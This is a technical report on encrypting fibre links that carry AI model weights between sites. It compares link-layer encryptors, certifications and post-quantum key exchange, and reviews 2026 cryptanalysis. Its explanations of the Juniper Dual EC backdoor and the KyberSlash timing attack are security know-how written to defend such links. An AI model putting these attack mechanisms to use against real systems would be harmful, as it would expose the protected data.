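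| IPsec, in its usual tunnel form | 54 to 57 with IPv4 | Microseconds in special hardware, more in software | Varies widely, often below the router's unencrypted speed | The encryptors' IP addresses, and the size and time of every packet |
| HAIPE | Similar to IPsec | Depends on the device | About 10 gigabits per second for well-known models | Much the same as with IPsec, unless the device pads its traffic |

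The overhead depends heavily on frame size. MACsec adds 32 bytes to each frame, made up of a 16-byte header and a 16-byte authentication tag, according to Cisco's *MACsec on NCS-5500*. Those bytes take up about 2 per cent of the link's capacity with 1,500-byte frames and more than a quarter with 64-byte frames. Weights travel in large frames, so the loss is small. The delay from encryption is also usually negligible compared with the roughly 500 microseconds that light takes to cross 100 kilometres of fibre.

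Speed is a better reason to prefer one layer over another. A 2.1-terabyte model takes 42 seconds over a 400-gigabit MACsec port, but 28 minutes over a 10-gigabit HAIPE device. Manufacturers build MACsec into the chips of fast ports. IP Infusion's *MACsec* page describes support for 100 and 400 gigabits. It also describes changing keys without losing a frame, which is possible because the receiver briefly accepts both the old key and the new one. Dedicated encryptors can be slower. Those in Thales TCT's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Program* run at up to 100 gigabits per second, so a full 400-gigabit link would need four at each end. However, a dedicated encryptor has fewer functions to attack than a router.

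The kind of line also limits the choice of encryption. OTN encryption and MACsec suit dark fibre, which the owner leases without the carrier's equipment, or a service that passes the owner's signals or frames through unchanged. IPsec also works across an ordinary IP network, where many routers must read the addresses. *Prevent an encryption bottleneck on high speed links*, by a Cisco engineer, recommends MACsec for fast links over Ethernet or dark fibre but still calls IPsec the dominant choice for long-distance networks.

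### Hiding when a transfer happens

MACsec and IPsec hide the contents of a transfer, but the burst of traffic still reveals that one is taking place. An owner can hide the burst by sending encrypted data at a constant rate at all times.

OTN makes it easy to hide when weights are being sent, because its equipment sends frames continuously and fills them with dummy data when there is no real data to send. If the encryptor also encrypts the filler, it looks exactly like encrypted weights. An Ethernet or IP encryptor can do much the same by padding every frame to the same length and inserting dummy frames when the line is idle. This costs almost nothing on leased dark fibre, since the lessee pays for the capacity anyway, but it may be expensive on a service that charges by volume.

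A tapper who cannot tell the transfers from the filler has to store all the traffic, not just one day's. This protection fails if the operator switches the link on only for transfers, or if another layer sits outside the constant-rate layer, because the tapper can then see the sizes and times of the outer layer's frames. It also does not protect against an insider who knows the transfer schedule.

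### What the approvals cover

A buyer can hardly inspect an encryptor's circuits and software, so much depends on who has tested it. The usual commercial test is FIPS 140-3, a US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which may be single chips or whole devices. According to Ezurio's *FIPS Cryptographic Modules*, accredited laboratories do the testing in a programme that NIST runs with Canada's Centre for Cyber Security. The standard has four levels:

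- **Level 1** requires approved algorithms and ordinary production-grade components.
- **Level 2** adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and separate logins for different roles.
- **Level 3** adds protection against opening the device and requires each operator to log in as an individual.
- **Level 4** adds the strongest physical protection, including against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

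For example, an older Level 3 encryptor from SafeNet has a closed steel case and erases the secrets inside if anyone tries to remove the cover. A thief who takes such a device gets no keys, but a Level 3 rating is little evidence of how well the rest of the software resists a remote attack.

A certificate applies only to particular versions of a product, so a buyer has to check that it covers the exact hardware and software on offer. An urgent security patch can put a device outside its certificate. Testing is also slow. The June 2026 *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs still listed Senetas's CN Series encryptors, which Thales distributes, as under test nine months after they were added to the list.

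The US government has traditionally used Type 1 equipment for classified information. The NSA itself certifies this equipment and controls its distribution. HAIPE devices belong to this class. An AI company cannot simply order them, and an agency that supplies them will expect the company to follow government rules for storing them and accounting for their keys.

The NSA's other route is Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), a programme that protects classified data with two layers of commercial encryption. For links between sites, each layer can be IPsec or MACsec, according to the NSA's *Capability Packages* page. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts it again with a different key. An attacker has to defeat both layers, so neither product needs to be as good as a Type 1 device. Buyers also face a deadline, since atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory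 Starting in 2027* reports that US government product evaluations will accept only products with the NSA's newer algorithms from January 2028.

A device can qualify under one of these approvals and rate low under another. Ruckus' *CommScope raises the bar for protection of classified data* (2021) offers the company's ICX 7450 switch as one of the two layers on a classified link, but Ruckus says the same switch meets only Level 1 of FIPS 140-3. The NSA's programme can accept such a device because the other layer makes up for its weaknesses.

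The SL5 draft combines the stricter parts of both approaches. It requires a pair of encryptors from different suppliers between facilities, each containing a module validated to Level 3 or higher. The Ruckus switch would not qualify as either device. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 a higher standard that may be preferable where the government cooperates, but they leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

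### Would a second supplier have stopped the Juniper backdoor?

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen encryption devices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two vulnerabilities. One let an attacker log in remotely as an administrator, and the other let an attacker decrypt recorded traffic without accessing the device.

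The second vulnerability came from the random-number generator, from which an encryptor takes its secret values. ScreenOS used a generator named Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had standardized. It works with two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and an internal secret s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ and takes its next secret from the point sP. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

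sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ),

so that person can compute the generator's next secret from its last output. Finding d for a given Q is a discrete logarithm problem, but whoever chooses Q can choose it so as to know d. The intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with another.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a later account of the same investigation, explains why this was enough to read the traffic. In the IPsec handshake, each device sends a random value unencrypted. ScreenOS sent 32 bytes straight from Dual EC, of which 30 came from a single point. An attacker had to guess only the other two bytes, from 65,536 possibilities, to predict the secret number the device would use in its Diffie–Hellman exchange. The researchers bought a NetScreen device, put their own Q into its software and decrypted a session without seeing any other traffic.

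Because of a programming error, ScreenOS skipped the second generator that Juniper had claimed masked the output of Dual EC. One part of the program changed a loop counter that another part relied on. The 2008 release that introduced Dual EC contained this error and also lengthened the random value in the handshake from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the 26 or so that the attack needs. An attacker who knew d for Juniper's original Q could therefore have read the traffic since 2008, although nobody has shown that anyone knew d.

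If a second encryptor from another supplier had been in series, the data would still have been encrypted after the attacker removed one layer, because the backdoor didn't work against a device with different software, keys and random-number generator. The remote login would also have been less useful. If the NetScreen device was the outer one, an intruder could have cut the connection but would have seen only data that the inner device had already encrypted. If it was the inner one, the intruder could not normally have reached it from the fibre, because the outer device discards every frame without a valid tag.

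A compromised inner device could still leak its session key to an accomplice monitoring the cable by making some frames longer or later than others, since the outer encryption does not hide their length or timing. An outer layer that sends at a constant rate would block this signal, which is a second reason to use one.

The Juniper case thus supports the two-supplier rule, but it also shows that two suppliers' products could share a flaw. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each product and the flaws are independent, the chance of breaking both is one in 400. The flaws are not independent if both products contain the same chip or software library, or follow the same bad standard. Two products that both used Dual EC with the same Q would have failed together. The SL5 draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so an owner could comply with it and still buy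 two devices with the same random number generator. The purchase contract should require each supplier to disclose where its random numbers, cryptographic software and main chips come from.

Signed firmware alone would not have helped against the ScreenOS backdoor, because a signature keeps out only changes made after the manufacturer signs the release, and the backdoor was already in the code that Juniper shipped. An owner can limit the damage from such a release by updating one supplier's device at a time and testing each new version on a separate link first, though a test would probably not reveal a changed constant. Delaying updates too long also leaves known flaws open.

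### When an encryptor fails or an end is compromised

An encryptor on a link that carries weights has to fail closed, which means that traffic stops if encryption fails. Not every product is set up this way, and some fail open, letting traffic continue unencrypted. For example, some MACsec equipment has a mode in which a port sends readable frames if it cannot agree on a key. This mode is convenient during installation, but if somebody forgets to turn it off, weights could cross the link unencrypted.

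When encryptors fail closed, every fault causes an outage, and a second layer of encryption adds more devices that can fail. Suppose that each encryptor works 99.9 per cent of the time and that faults are independent. The link is then down for about 17.5 hours a year with one encryptor at each end, and about 35 hours with two. A complete second path with four more encryptors would reduce this to around 8 minutes, provided that the traffic switches over at once. Thiergart and colleagues still list the design of such backups as an open question. Whether a link needs a backup depends on its traffic. The transfer of a finished model can wait a day for a replacement device, but an outage during a training run that exchanges gradients between two clusters may leave thousands of expensive chips idle, and the operators will be under pressure to bypass the broken encryptor.

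Even perfect encryptors protect data only while it travels between them. The authentication tag proves that a frame came from the device at the other end and wasn't changed on the way, but not that its contents are genuine. If an attacker controls a server at the sending site and replaces the weights with a sabotaged version, the encryptors will deliver it with valid tags. The owner can guard against this by having a separate, better-protected system sign each finished model and by checking the signature before anyone loads the file.

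The theft of weights from a server at either end requires a different defence. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips themselves to decrypt the weights, so that the surrounding servers and the encryptors handle only encrypted data. Current chips cannot fully do this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the isolation of the chip's memory depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are generally not designed to resist physical attacks. Until chips improve, an intruder in a server that handles the unencrypted weights can read them before they reach the first encryptor, and only a limit on the site's outgoing bandwidth would slow the theft.

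## How do two sites agree on keys a quantum computer cannot recover?

Diffie–Hellman fails against a quantum computer because Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms. ML-KEM, the US standard that replaces it, relies on a problem called learning with errors, in which the attacker has to solve a set of linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong.

### Hiding a secret behind small errors

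A toy version needs only two unknown whole numbers, x and y. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. An encryptor picks the secret x = 2, y = −1 and publishes two equations, after adding 1 to the first right-hand side and subtracting 1 from the second:

23x + 67y ≈ 81

88x + 41y ≈ 33

The exact values are 80 and 34, and anyone who had them could find the secret with school algebra. The same algebra applied to the published values gives x = 76, y = 52, far from the secret. An attacker can still solve this toy example by trying all nine combinations of errors from −1 to 1, because only one of them leads to a small x and y. ML-KEM-1024 has 1,024 unknowns and errors from −2 to 2, so there are 5¹⁰²⁴ combinations. Better attacks exist, but even the best published ones need far more computation than any computer, quantum or not, can perform. They treat the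 problem as geometry, where the right-hand sides that error-free equations can produce form a lattice and the attacker looks for the lattice point nearest to the published values.

The far end can use the two equations to send a bit without knowing the secret. It subtracts the second equation from the first and adds small errors of its own, which gives 37x + 26y ≈ 47. To send a 1, it adds 50, about half of 101, to the right-hand side. To send a 0, it adds nothing. Suppose it sends 37, 26 and 97. The owner of the secret computes

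97 − (37 × 2 + 26 × (−1)) = 49,

which is close to 50, so the bit is 1. With 47 in place of 97, the result would have been −1, which is close to 0.

NIST's standard, *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism*, sets the modulus at 3,329 and uses a polynomial with 256 coefficients in place of each number in the toy example, so one ciphertext can carry 256 bits. In ML-KEM-1024, the left-hand sides of the equations come from 16 such polynomials, or 4,096 numbers. The rule for multiplying polynomials expands these into a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. This regularity, which is the "structure" in structured lattices, keeps the keys short but may also help attackers.

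### From a key pair to a shared secret

An exchange between two encryptors, A and B, has these steps:

1. A draws two random 32-byte seeds. From one it computes the left-hand sides, the secret and the errors. It sends B a public key, which contains the noisy right-hand sides and a short seed for rebuilding the left-hand sides. A keeps the other seed for step 4.
2. B picks a random 32-byte value m and hashes it together with a hash of A's public key. The output gives B the 32-byte shared secret and a seed for every error that the encryption needs. B encrypts m with these errors and sends A the ciphertext. NIST calls this step encapsulation.
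3. A decrypts the ciphertext and hashes the result in the same way, which should give the same shared secret and the same seed.
4. A encrypts the result again with that seed. If the new ciphertext matches the one from B exactly, A uses the shared secret. If it doesn't, A uses a hash of its spare seed and the ciphertext, a random-looking value that nobody else can compute. Steps 3 and 4 together are decapsulation.

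Without the check in step 4, an attacker could find A's secret by sending tampered ciphertexts. In the toy example, the attacker would build a ciphertext with known errors and shift its last number a little further on each attempt, until A recovered the wrong bit and the connection failed. The attacker could then work out from the size of the shift how far A's result was from 0 or 50, a distance that depends on A's secret and errors in a known way. Each round therefore gives the attacker an exact equation, and enough of these reveal the secret. With the check, every tampered ciphertext makes the connection fail, whatever A's secret is, so the attacker learns nothing from the failures.

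Even when both sites follow the protocol, the errors can add up by chance and flip a bit. NIST chose the parameters of ML-KEM-1024 so that this happens about once in 2¹⁷⁵ exchanges.

The messages are larger than those of the elliptic-curve exchange they replace. Kampanakis (2026), in *Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol*, lists the sizes for ML-KEM:

| Method | Sent by A | Sent by B | Time on a 400-gigabit link |
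|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 4 nanoseconds |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 45 nanoseconds |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 63 nanoseconds |

If two encryptors run ML-KEM-1024 every hour and sign each exchange with the largest version of ML-DSA, they use less than one ten-billionth of the link's capacity. The calculations take well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor. Choosing ML-KEM-768 instead would therefore save a negligible amount of capacity and computing time.

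### The route through IPsec

IPsec encryptors agree on keys with a protocol called Internet Key Exchange version 2 (IKEv2). Its opening message has to fit into one packet, because IKEv2 cannot split it, and a 1,568-byte key does not fit into the 1,500 bytes that most networks accept. The IETF, which sets internet standards, solved this with two additions. RFC 9242 (2022) inserts an intermediate exchange whose messages the encryptors can split, and RFC 9370 (2023) lets them run up to seven extra key exchanges and combine the results. With ML-KEM, the handshake goes as follows:

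1. In the opening exchange, the encryptors send each other elliptic-curve values and random numbers, N₁ and N₂. They derive a first set of keys and use it to encrypt the intermediate exchange.
2. In the intermediate exchange, A sends its ML-KEM public key and B returns the ciphertext.
3. Both ends compute a new seed from a key k of the first set and the ML-KEM secret s:

   new seed = PRF(k, s ‖ N₁ ‖ N₂).

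PRF is a keyed hash function, and ‖ joins values end to end.
4. Both ends replace the first set of keys with keys derived from the new seed. Under the new keys, each end signs a record of the earlier messages and checks the other's signature.
5. Both ends derive the session keys for the traffic from the new seed. They can run ML-KEM again whenever they replace a session key.

An attacker needs both k and s to compute the new seed, so breaking only the elliptic curve (which gives k) or only ML-KEM (which gives s) is not enough. Kampanakis cautions that researchers have proved this way of combining secrets safe against an eavesdropper, but have not proved it safe in the stronger model that covers an active attacker.

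By July 2026, Kampanakis's specification had been approved and was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a standard. Manufacturers can already build to it, though a careful buyer will want them to commit to supporting the final text. Encryptors can also mix in a pre-shared key during the intermediate exchange, using the method announced in the RFC Editor's *RFC 9867 on Mixing Preshared Keys in the IKE_INTERMEDIATE and CREATE_CHILD_SA Exchanges* (2025).

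IKEv2 has a known weakness during the changeover to ML-KEM. If both ends still accept a handshake without ML-KEM, an attacker in the path can make them use one. The attacker must then break the elliptic-curve exchange before the handshake finishes, which would take a fast quantum computer and some skill at delaying messages. Kampanakis's simplest remedy is to turn off every option that lacks ML-KEM, which is easy when one party owns both encryptors.

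The owner of a fixed link can also omit the elliptic-curve key exchange. The specification allows ML-KEM-1024 in the opening message if the path is certain to accept large packets, and on dark fibre the owner knows what packet sizes the path accepts.

### Where ML-KEM fits into MACsec

MACsec encryptors instead obtain session keys through MACsec Key Agreement, a protocol that starts from a secret both ends already share, the connectivity association key (CAK). Each end derives two keys from the CAK, one for encrypting other keys and one for authenticating messages. The ends then exchange short messages every two seconds and choose one device as the key server. The key server generates a session key, encrypts it with AES under the first derived key and sends it over the fibre. It sends a new session key before the packet counter runs out.

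MACsec Key Agreement uses only symmetric cryptography, so Shor's algorithm does not threaten it, and it has no step that ML-KEM could replace. Its weakness is that it encrypts every session key it sends over the fibre under the same long-term key, the CAK. An attacker who records the link for a year and then steals the CAK from one device can decrypt all the session keys and use them to decrypt the year's traffic. The protocol therefore lacks forward secrecy, which protects recorded traffic even if long-term keys are later stolen. IKEv2 with ML-KEM provides forward secrecy if the encryptors delete each private key after use.

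The two devices can use ML-KEM when they obtain the CAK. A technician may install the CAK by hand, which makes it a pre-shared key, or the devices can derive it from a handshake in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. If that handshake uses only elliptic curves, an attacker with a recording of the link's traffic and a quantum computer can recover the CAK and everything it protects. The IETF has approved a TLS 1.3 handshake that combines elliptic curves with ML-KEM, and devices that support it can produce a CAK that resists quantum computers. If they repeat the handshake every day, a stolen CAK exposes only one day of traffic.

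A manufacturer may call its MACsec equipment "quantum-safe" merely because it uses AES-256. The buyer should ask how the device gets its CAK.

### Proving who is at the far end

ML-KEM does not show who sent a public key, so an encryptor needs a signature or another proof of identity. ML-DSA, the standard for lattice signatures, uses the same kind of noisy equations. The signer's public key consists of a table A and the values t = As + e, where s and e are small and secret. To sign a message, the signer

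1. picks a random y and computes w = Ay,
2. hashes the message together with a rounded version of w, which gives c,
3. computes z = y + cs and sends z and c.

The other end computes

Az − ct = Ay + cAs − cAs − ce = w − ce.

Since ce is small, this rounds to the same value as w, and hashing it with the message gives c again. Someone who does not know s would have to find a small z that passes this test, which is a hard lattice problem. Some values of z would reveal a little about s, so the signer discards those and starts again with a new y.

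*Signature Authentication in the Internet Key Exchange Version 2 (IKEv2) using PQC* (Reddy, Smyslov and Fluhrer, 2026) specifies how IPsec devices use ML-DSA. It also covers SLH-DSA, a standard for signatures that rely only on hash functions. In August 2026 the document was less far along than Kampanakis's, and the IETF's steering group was still reviewing it. To make a hash-based signature, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret values and then reveals some of those values, with the message determining which ones. Each such key can be used for only one signature, so SLH-DSA arranges an enormous number of them in trees under one public key.

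An attack on lattices would not affect SLH-DSA. It signs slowly, and its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 4,627 for the largest version of ML-DSA. These drawbacks hardly matter on a link that needs only one signature an hour, so an owner who distrusts lattices can use SLH-DSA there.

Whatever the algorithm, each encryptor needs a way to verify which public key belongs to the other. On the internet, certificate authorities vouch for servers' keys, and anyone who steals or forges an authority's signing key can pose as any server. A fixed link can avoid this risk by pinning keys. A technician reads a hash of one encryptor's public key from its screen, and another enters it into the encryptor at the far end, which from then on accepts only pinned keys. A replacement encryptor's key must be pinned too, so the owner should keep a spare at each site and pin its key at the other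 site in advance.

Pinning also allows authentication without signatures. Wang and Smyslov (2026), in *KEM-based Authentication for IKEv2*, propose that each device hold a long-term key pair for a method such as ML-KEM, and their draft has a section on installing the public key beforehand. The other device encapsulates a secret to that public key, and only the device with the matching private key can recover it. The proposal is at an early stage, and it would require the encryptor to reuse the same private key. Kampanakis forbids this for ordinary key establishment, where every exchange needs a fresh key pair.

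### KyberSlash

A program can follow the ML-KEM standard correctly and still leak the secret key through the time it takes to run. In late 2023, researchers found such a leak, which they named KyberSlash, in several implementations of Kyber, the design from which NIST derived ML-KEM. The official reference code was among them. The code divided a secret number by the modulus, 3,329, to decide whether a decrypted value was closer to 0 or to half the modulus, and many processors take longer to divide some numbers than others.

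The researchers sent a device many specially prepared ciphertexts and timed how long it took to process them. They recovered the secret key within a few hours on a Raspberry Pi 2 and on a small Arm processor. A variant that exploited the timing of a division in the re-encryption step took only minutes. Re-encryption is part of the check that defeats tampered ciphertexts, so that check was leaking the key.

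Programmers fixed the timing leak by replacing the division with a multiplication by 80,635 and then dropping the last 28 binary digits, which gives the same result and takes the same time for every input. The main libraries adopted the fix quickly. But in 2024 a researcher at the company PQShield showed that some versions of the Clang compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, had introduced another timing leak when compiling source code that had none.

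KyberSlash would have done little damage on a link that follows Kampanakis's rule. The attack needs many measurements of one private key, and an encryptor that makes a new key pair for every exchange allows only one measurement of each key. A device loses this protection if it reuses its key to save time or proves its identity with a long-term ML-KEM key. Researchers have produced ML-KEM code with a machine-checked proof that it matches the standard and that its timing does not depend on secrets, so buyers can ask for such code. *CRYPTREC* (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation for the Japanese programme of that name, treats such leaks as a separate subject alongside the hardness of the mathematics.

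### Should a classical algorithm stay in the mix?

The usual IPsec handshake is a hybrid of elliptic-curve key exchange and ML-KEM. Government agencies disagree on whether the elliptic-curve half is worth keeping for security.

The NSA does not require hybrid key exchange, which combines ML-KEM with a classical algorithm. In its CNSA 2.0 guidance, the agency says it is confident in ML-KEM and argues that a second algorithm makes products more complex, harder to test and less likely to work with one another. Faulty software and wrong settings cause more breaches than broken mathematics, so the extra complexity adds risk. Organisations would also have to migrate again later to remove the classical algorithm. The NSA does accept hybrids where a protocol needs them to cope with large keys, as IKEv2 often does.

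*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget office, lets civilian agencies decide whether to use hybrids but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI, the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, have favoured hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Researchers have studied elliptic curves for four decades and lattice schemes like ML-KEM for much less time, and the agencies worry that somebody will find a weakness in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit. Researchers found such a weakness in another candidate, SIKE, after it had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition. In 2022, two of them broke it in about an hour on one processor core. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic curve,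 so the break did not expose that traffic. A hybrid also limits the damage from a faulty ML-KEM implementation. ANSSI has treated hybrids as a transitional measure that could become optional after 2030, and both agencies have accepted hash-based signatures used alone.

The dispute has been fiercest over TLS. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein has filed repeated appeals within the IETF against a specification that uses ML-KEM alone, and he accuses the NSA of pushing for weaker standards. Dual EC is a good reason not to rely on the NSA's word alone. But ML-KEM came out of an open competition, and most of its designers were European academics, so the Dual EC precedent isn't evidence that ML-KEM has a backdoor.

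The case for the hybrid is stronger on a fixed link than on the internet. The elliptic curve adds only 192 bytes per exchange, the owner has just two devices to configure, and the standard IPsec method includes the curve anyway. The complexity that the NSA objects to matters more to an agency with thousands of products from different suppliers.

However, once an attacker has a quantum computer, the elliptic curve no longer adds any protection, and a flaw in ML-KEM would then expose every recording of the link. If the most alarming reading of the NSA's December 2026 warning is right, some curves may add little protection even now. An owner who wants a backup for ML-KEM that a quantum computer cannot break has to add a different kind of secret, such as a pre-shared key.

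Hybrids make less sense for signatures, because a forged signature works only while a connection is being set up, and the owner can replace a broken algorithm before an attacker uses it. A separate IETF draft does describe how to combine classical and post-quantum signatures in IKEv2.

### Which rules apply to an AI link?

The strictest rules are those for national security systems. US law defines these as systems that an agency, or somebody acting for it, uses for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. CNSA 2.0 prescribes the following algorithms for them:

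- ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment
- ML-DSA-87, the largest version, for signatures
- AES-256 for encryption
- SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing

CNSA 2.0 also permits two older hash-based schemes for signing software and firmware, but not SLH-DSA. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must support CNSA 2.0 unless the NSA grants an exception. Agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support it by the end of 2030.

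Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets deadlines for the rest of the federal government. Agencies must move their "high value assets" and "high impact systems", the ones whose failure or exposure would do the most harm, to PQC for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for signatures by 31 December 2031. The previous target for the whole government was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). The White House's website lists the order as 14409, the same number as the AI order issued three weeks earlier, but the *Federal Register* lists it as 14412.

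Vought's memo, issued two days after the order, turned these dates into a schedule. Agencies had 120 days to submit their plans and should run pilots in 2027 and 2028. They must give priority to systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030, and have until 2035 to convert the rest. One line of the memo advises against protocols based on symmetric keys, which could count against a MACsec link whose only secret is a pre-shared CAK.

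Neither the order nor the memo specifies how a private company must encrypt a link between its own sites. But the order requires a proposed rule, due by 19 December 2026, that would require certain federal contractors to follow NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. The rule could apply to an AI company that sells to the government, but whether it covers links that carry no government data will depend on the final wording.

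| Link | CNSA 2.0 | Order 14412 and the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Between two sites of one AI company | No | No, unless the contractor rule reaches it |
| From a company to a civilian agency that tests models | No, if the work is unclassified | Yes for the agency's system, if it is high-value or high-impact |
| From a company to a classified government network | Yes | No |
| Between two classified government networks | Yes | No |

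The purely private link in the first row has no binding deadline, though it may carry the most valuable weights. A company that expects to connect to a classified network later has a practical reason to buy now the equipment that supports CNSA 2.0, since it would otherwise have to replace its encryptors. Such equipment can still run ML-KEM-1024 together with an elliptic-curve key exchange on the company's own links.

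The federal deadlines are also too late to protect some of the data. If a quantum computer can break elliptic curves in January 2030, an agency that waits until the last permitted day to change its key establishment will have sent eleven months of traffic that an attacker can read almost immediately. A company with two encryptors and a supplier that already offers ML-KEM can finish the same change in 2027.

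## How far can the mathematics be trusted after the attacks of 2026?

Nobody has proved that the lattice problem behind ML-KEM is hard. Cryptographers trust it because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed, and in 2026 these attempts began to include work by AI models. No published attack works against AES-256 or ML-KEM-1024, the algorithms a new link would use. But one of the 2026 attacks exploits the same algebraic regularity that keeps ML-KEM's keys short.

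### HAWK and a shortened AES

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One weakens HAWK, a signature scheme. According to The Hacker News, HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that NIST had advanced in its search for additional signature standards. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. The model found a previously unexploited symmetry in HAWK's lattice that shortens the search for the private key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack reduces the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million.

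HAWK-256 is only a practice target. The versions meant for real use are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their planned security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it. The attack does not work against ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because it depends on a symmetry specific to HAWK.

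The cost of the discovery matters more to a link's owner than HAWK itself. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but the model needed only about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher supervising it was not a lattice specialist. The top attacker in the SL5 draft has a budget of $1 billion, which would pay for 10,000 such searches, and would keep the results secret.

The other attack concerns AES, which scrambles each block by repeating a step called a round. AES-128 has 10 rounds and AES-256 has 14. The model improved the best attack on a 7-round version of AES-128. The attacker computes a huge table in advance, then looks up values derived from the encrypted data. Earlier attacks had to try 256 values of one unknown for each lookup. The model found a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, and after some extra computing the attack is 200 to 800 times faster. But the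 attacker must still get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choice under one key, which would take about 400 trillion years to send over a 400-gigabit link.

The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Cryptographers spent part of August similarly checking a claim that would have mattered far more if correct.

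### Simon's claim against all lattices

In summer 2026, Daniel Simon, an Amazon Web Services researcher whose 1994 algorithm led to Shor's, posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, a quantum computer receives many quantum states, each combining two numbers that differ by the same secret amount, and must find that amount. Measuring a state reveals only one of its two numbers, which is useless alone. Oded Regev showed in 2004 that an efficient solution to this problem would also solve some of the lattice problems that cryptographers rely on. The best known method takes about 2^√n steps for a secret of n bits, ignoring constants. Simon claimed that his takes a polynomial number, meaning a fixed power of n.

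The consultant Marin Ivezic tracked the review of Simon's draft in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Several specialists, including Bernstein and a co-author of earlier work on which Simon built, checked the draft together online and within days found gaps in two of its central steps. On 15 August, Ivezic reported a stronger objection. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm itself cannot work, even if the argument for it is repaired. It uses only about the top third of each number it measures, and they showed that this reveals almost nothing about even the last bit of the secret. The algorithm either gives wrong answers or needs at least about 2^(n/9) steps.

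Simon posted a revised version on 8 October that responds to this result. The three have not withdrawn their proof, and neither side describes a practical attack on ML-KEM. Simon's claim therefore gives an owner no reason to change a link, but it matters when choosing a backup, because the algorithm would have most directly threatened unstructured lattices. These lack ML-KEM's algebraic regularity, and cryptographers usually recommend them as the cautious alternative.

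### What Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. It had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

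Two numbers describe such a lattice. The degree n is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank k is the number of polynomials that make up the secret. ML-KEM has n = 256 in all three versions and k = 2, 3 or 4. Multiplying one of its polynomials by x moves every coefficient up one place, except the last, which moves to the front with its sign reversed. An attacker can therefore derive 255 more noisy equations from each one. The new algorithm exploits this regularity, whereas the most practical attacks essentially ignore it, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

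The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers that went public that weekend, gives the running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, it is

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, the exponent of 2 in this cost grows with the square of log n. In the older attacks, it grows roughly in proportion to n itself, which is much faster. The new algorithm must therefore win eventually, but it starts from an enormous cost. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM.

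The table shows how the number of operations each attack needs grows, assuming that at n = 256 the new attack needs exactly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the best older attack needs 2¹⁴⁰. The value assumed for the new attack favors the attacker.

| Degree n | Best older attack | New quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256, as in ML-KEM | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵⁶⁰ | 2¹⁵⁶³ |
| 4,096 | 2²²⁴⁰ | 2²²⁵⁰ |
| 16,384 | 2⁸⁹⁶⁰ | 2³⁰⁶³ |

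The new attack starts to outperform the other only at a degree just above 4,096, where neither attack is feasible. Counting the new attack's true initial work would raise that threshold further.

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) also estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. According to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, the attacker would also need billions of reliable qubits, compared with roughly 1,300 logical qubits to break RSA-2048. Anyone who owned such a machine could have broken RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography long before then.

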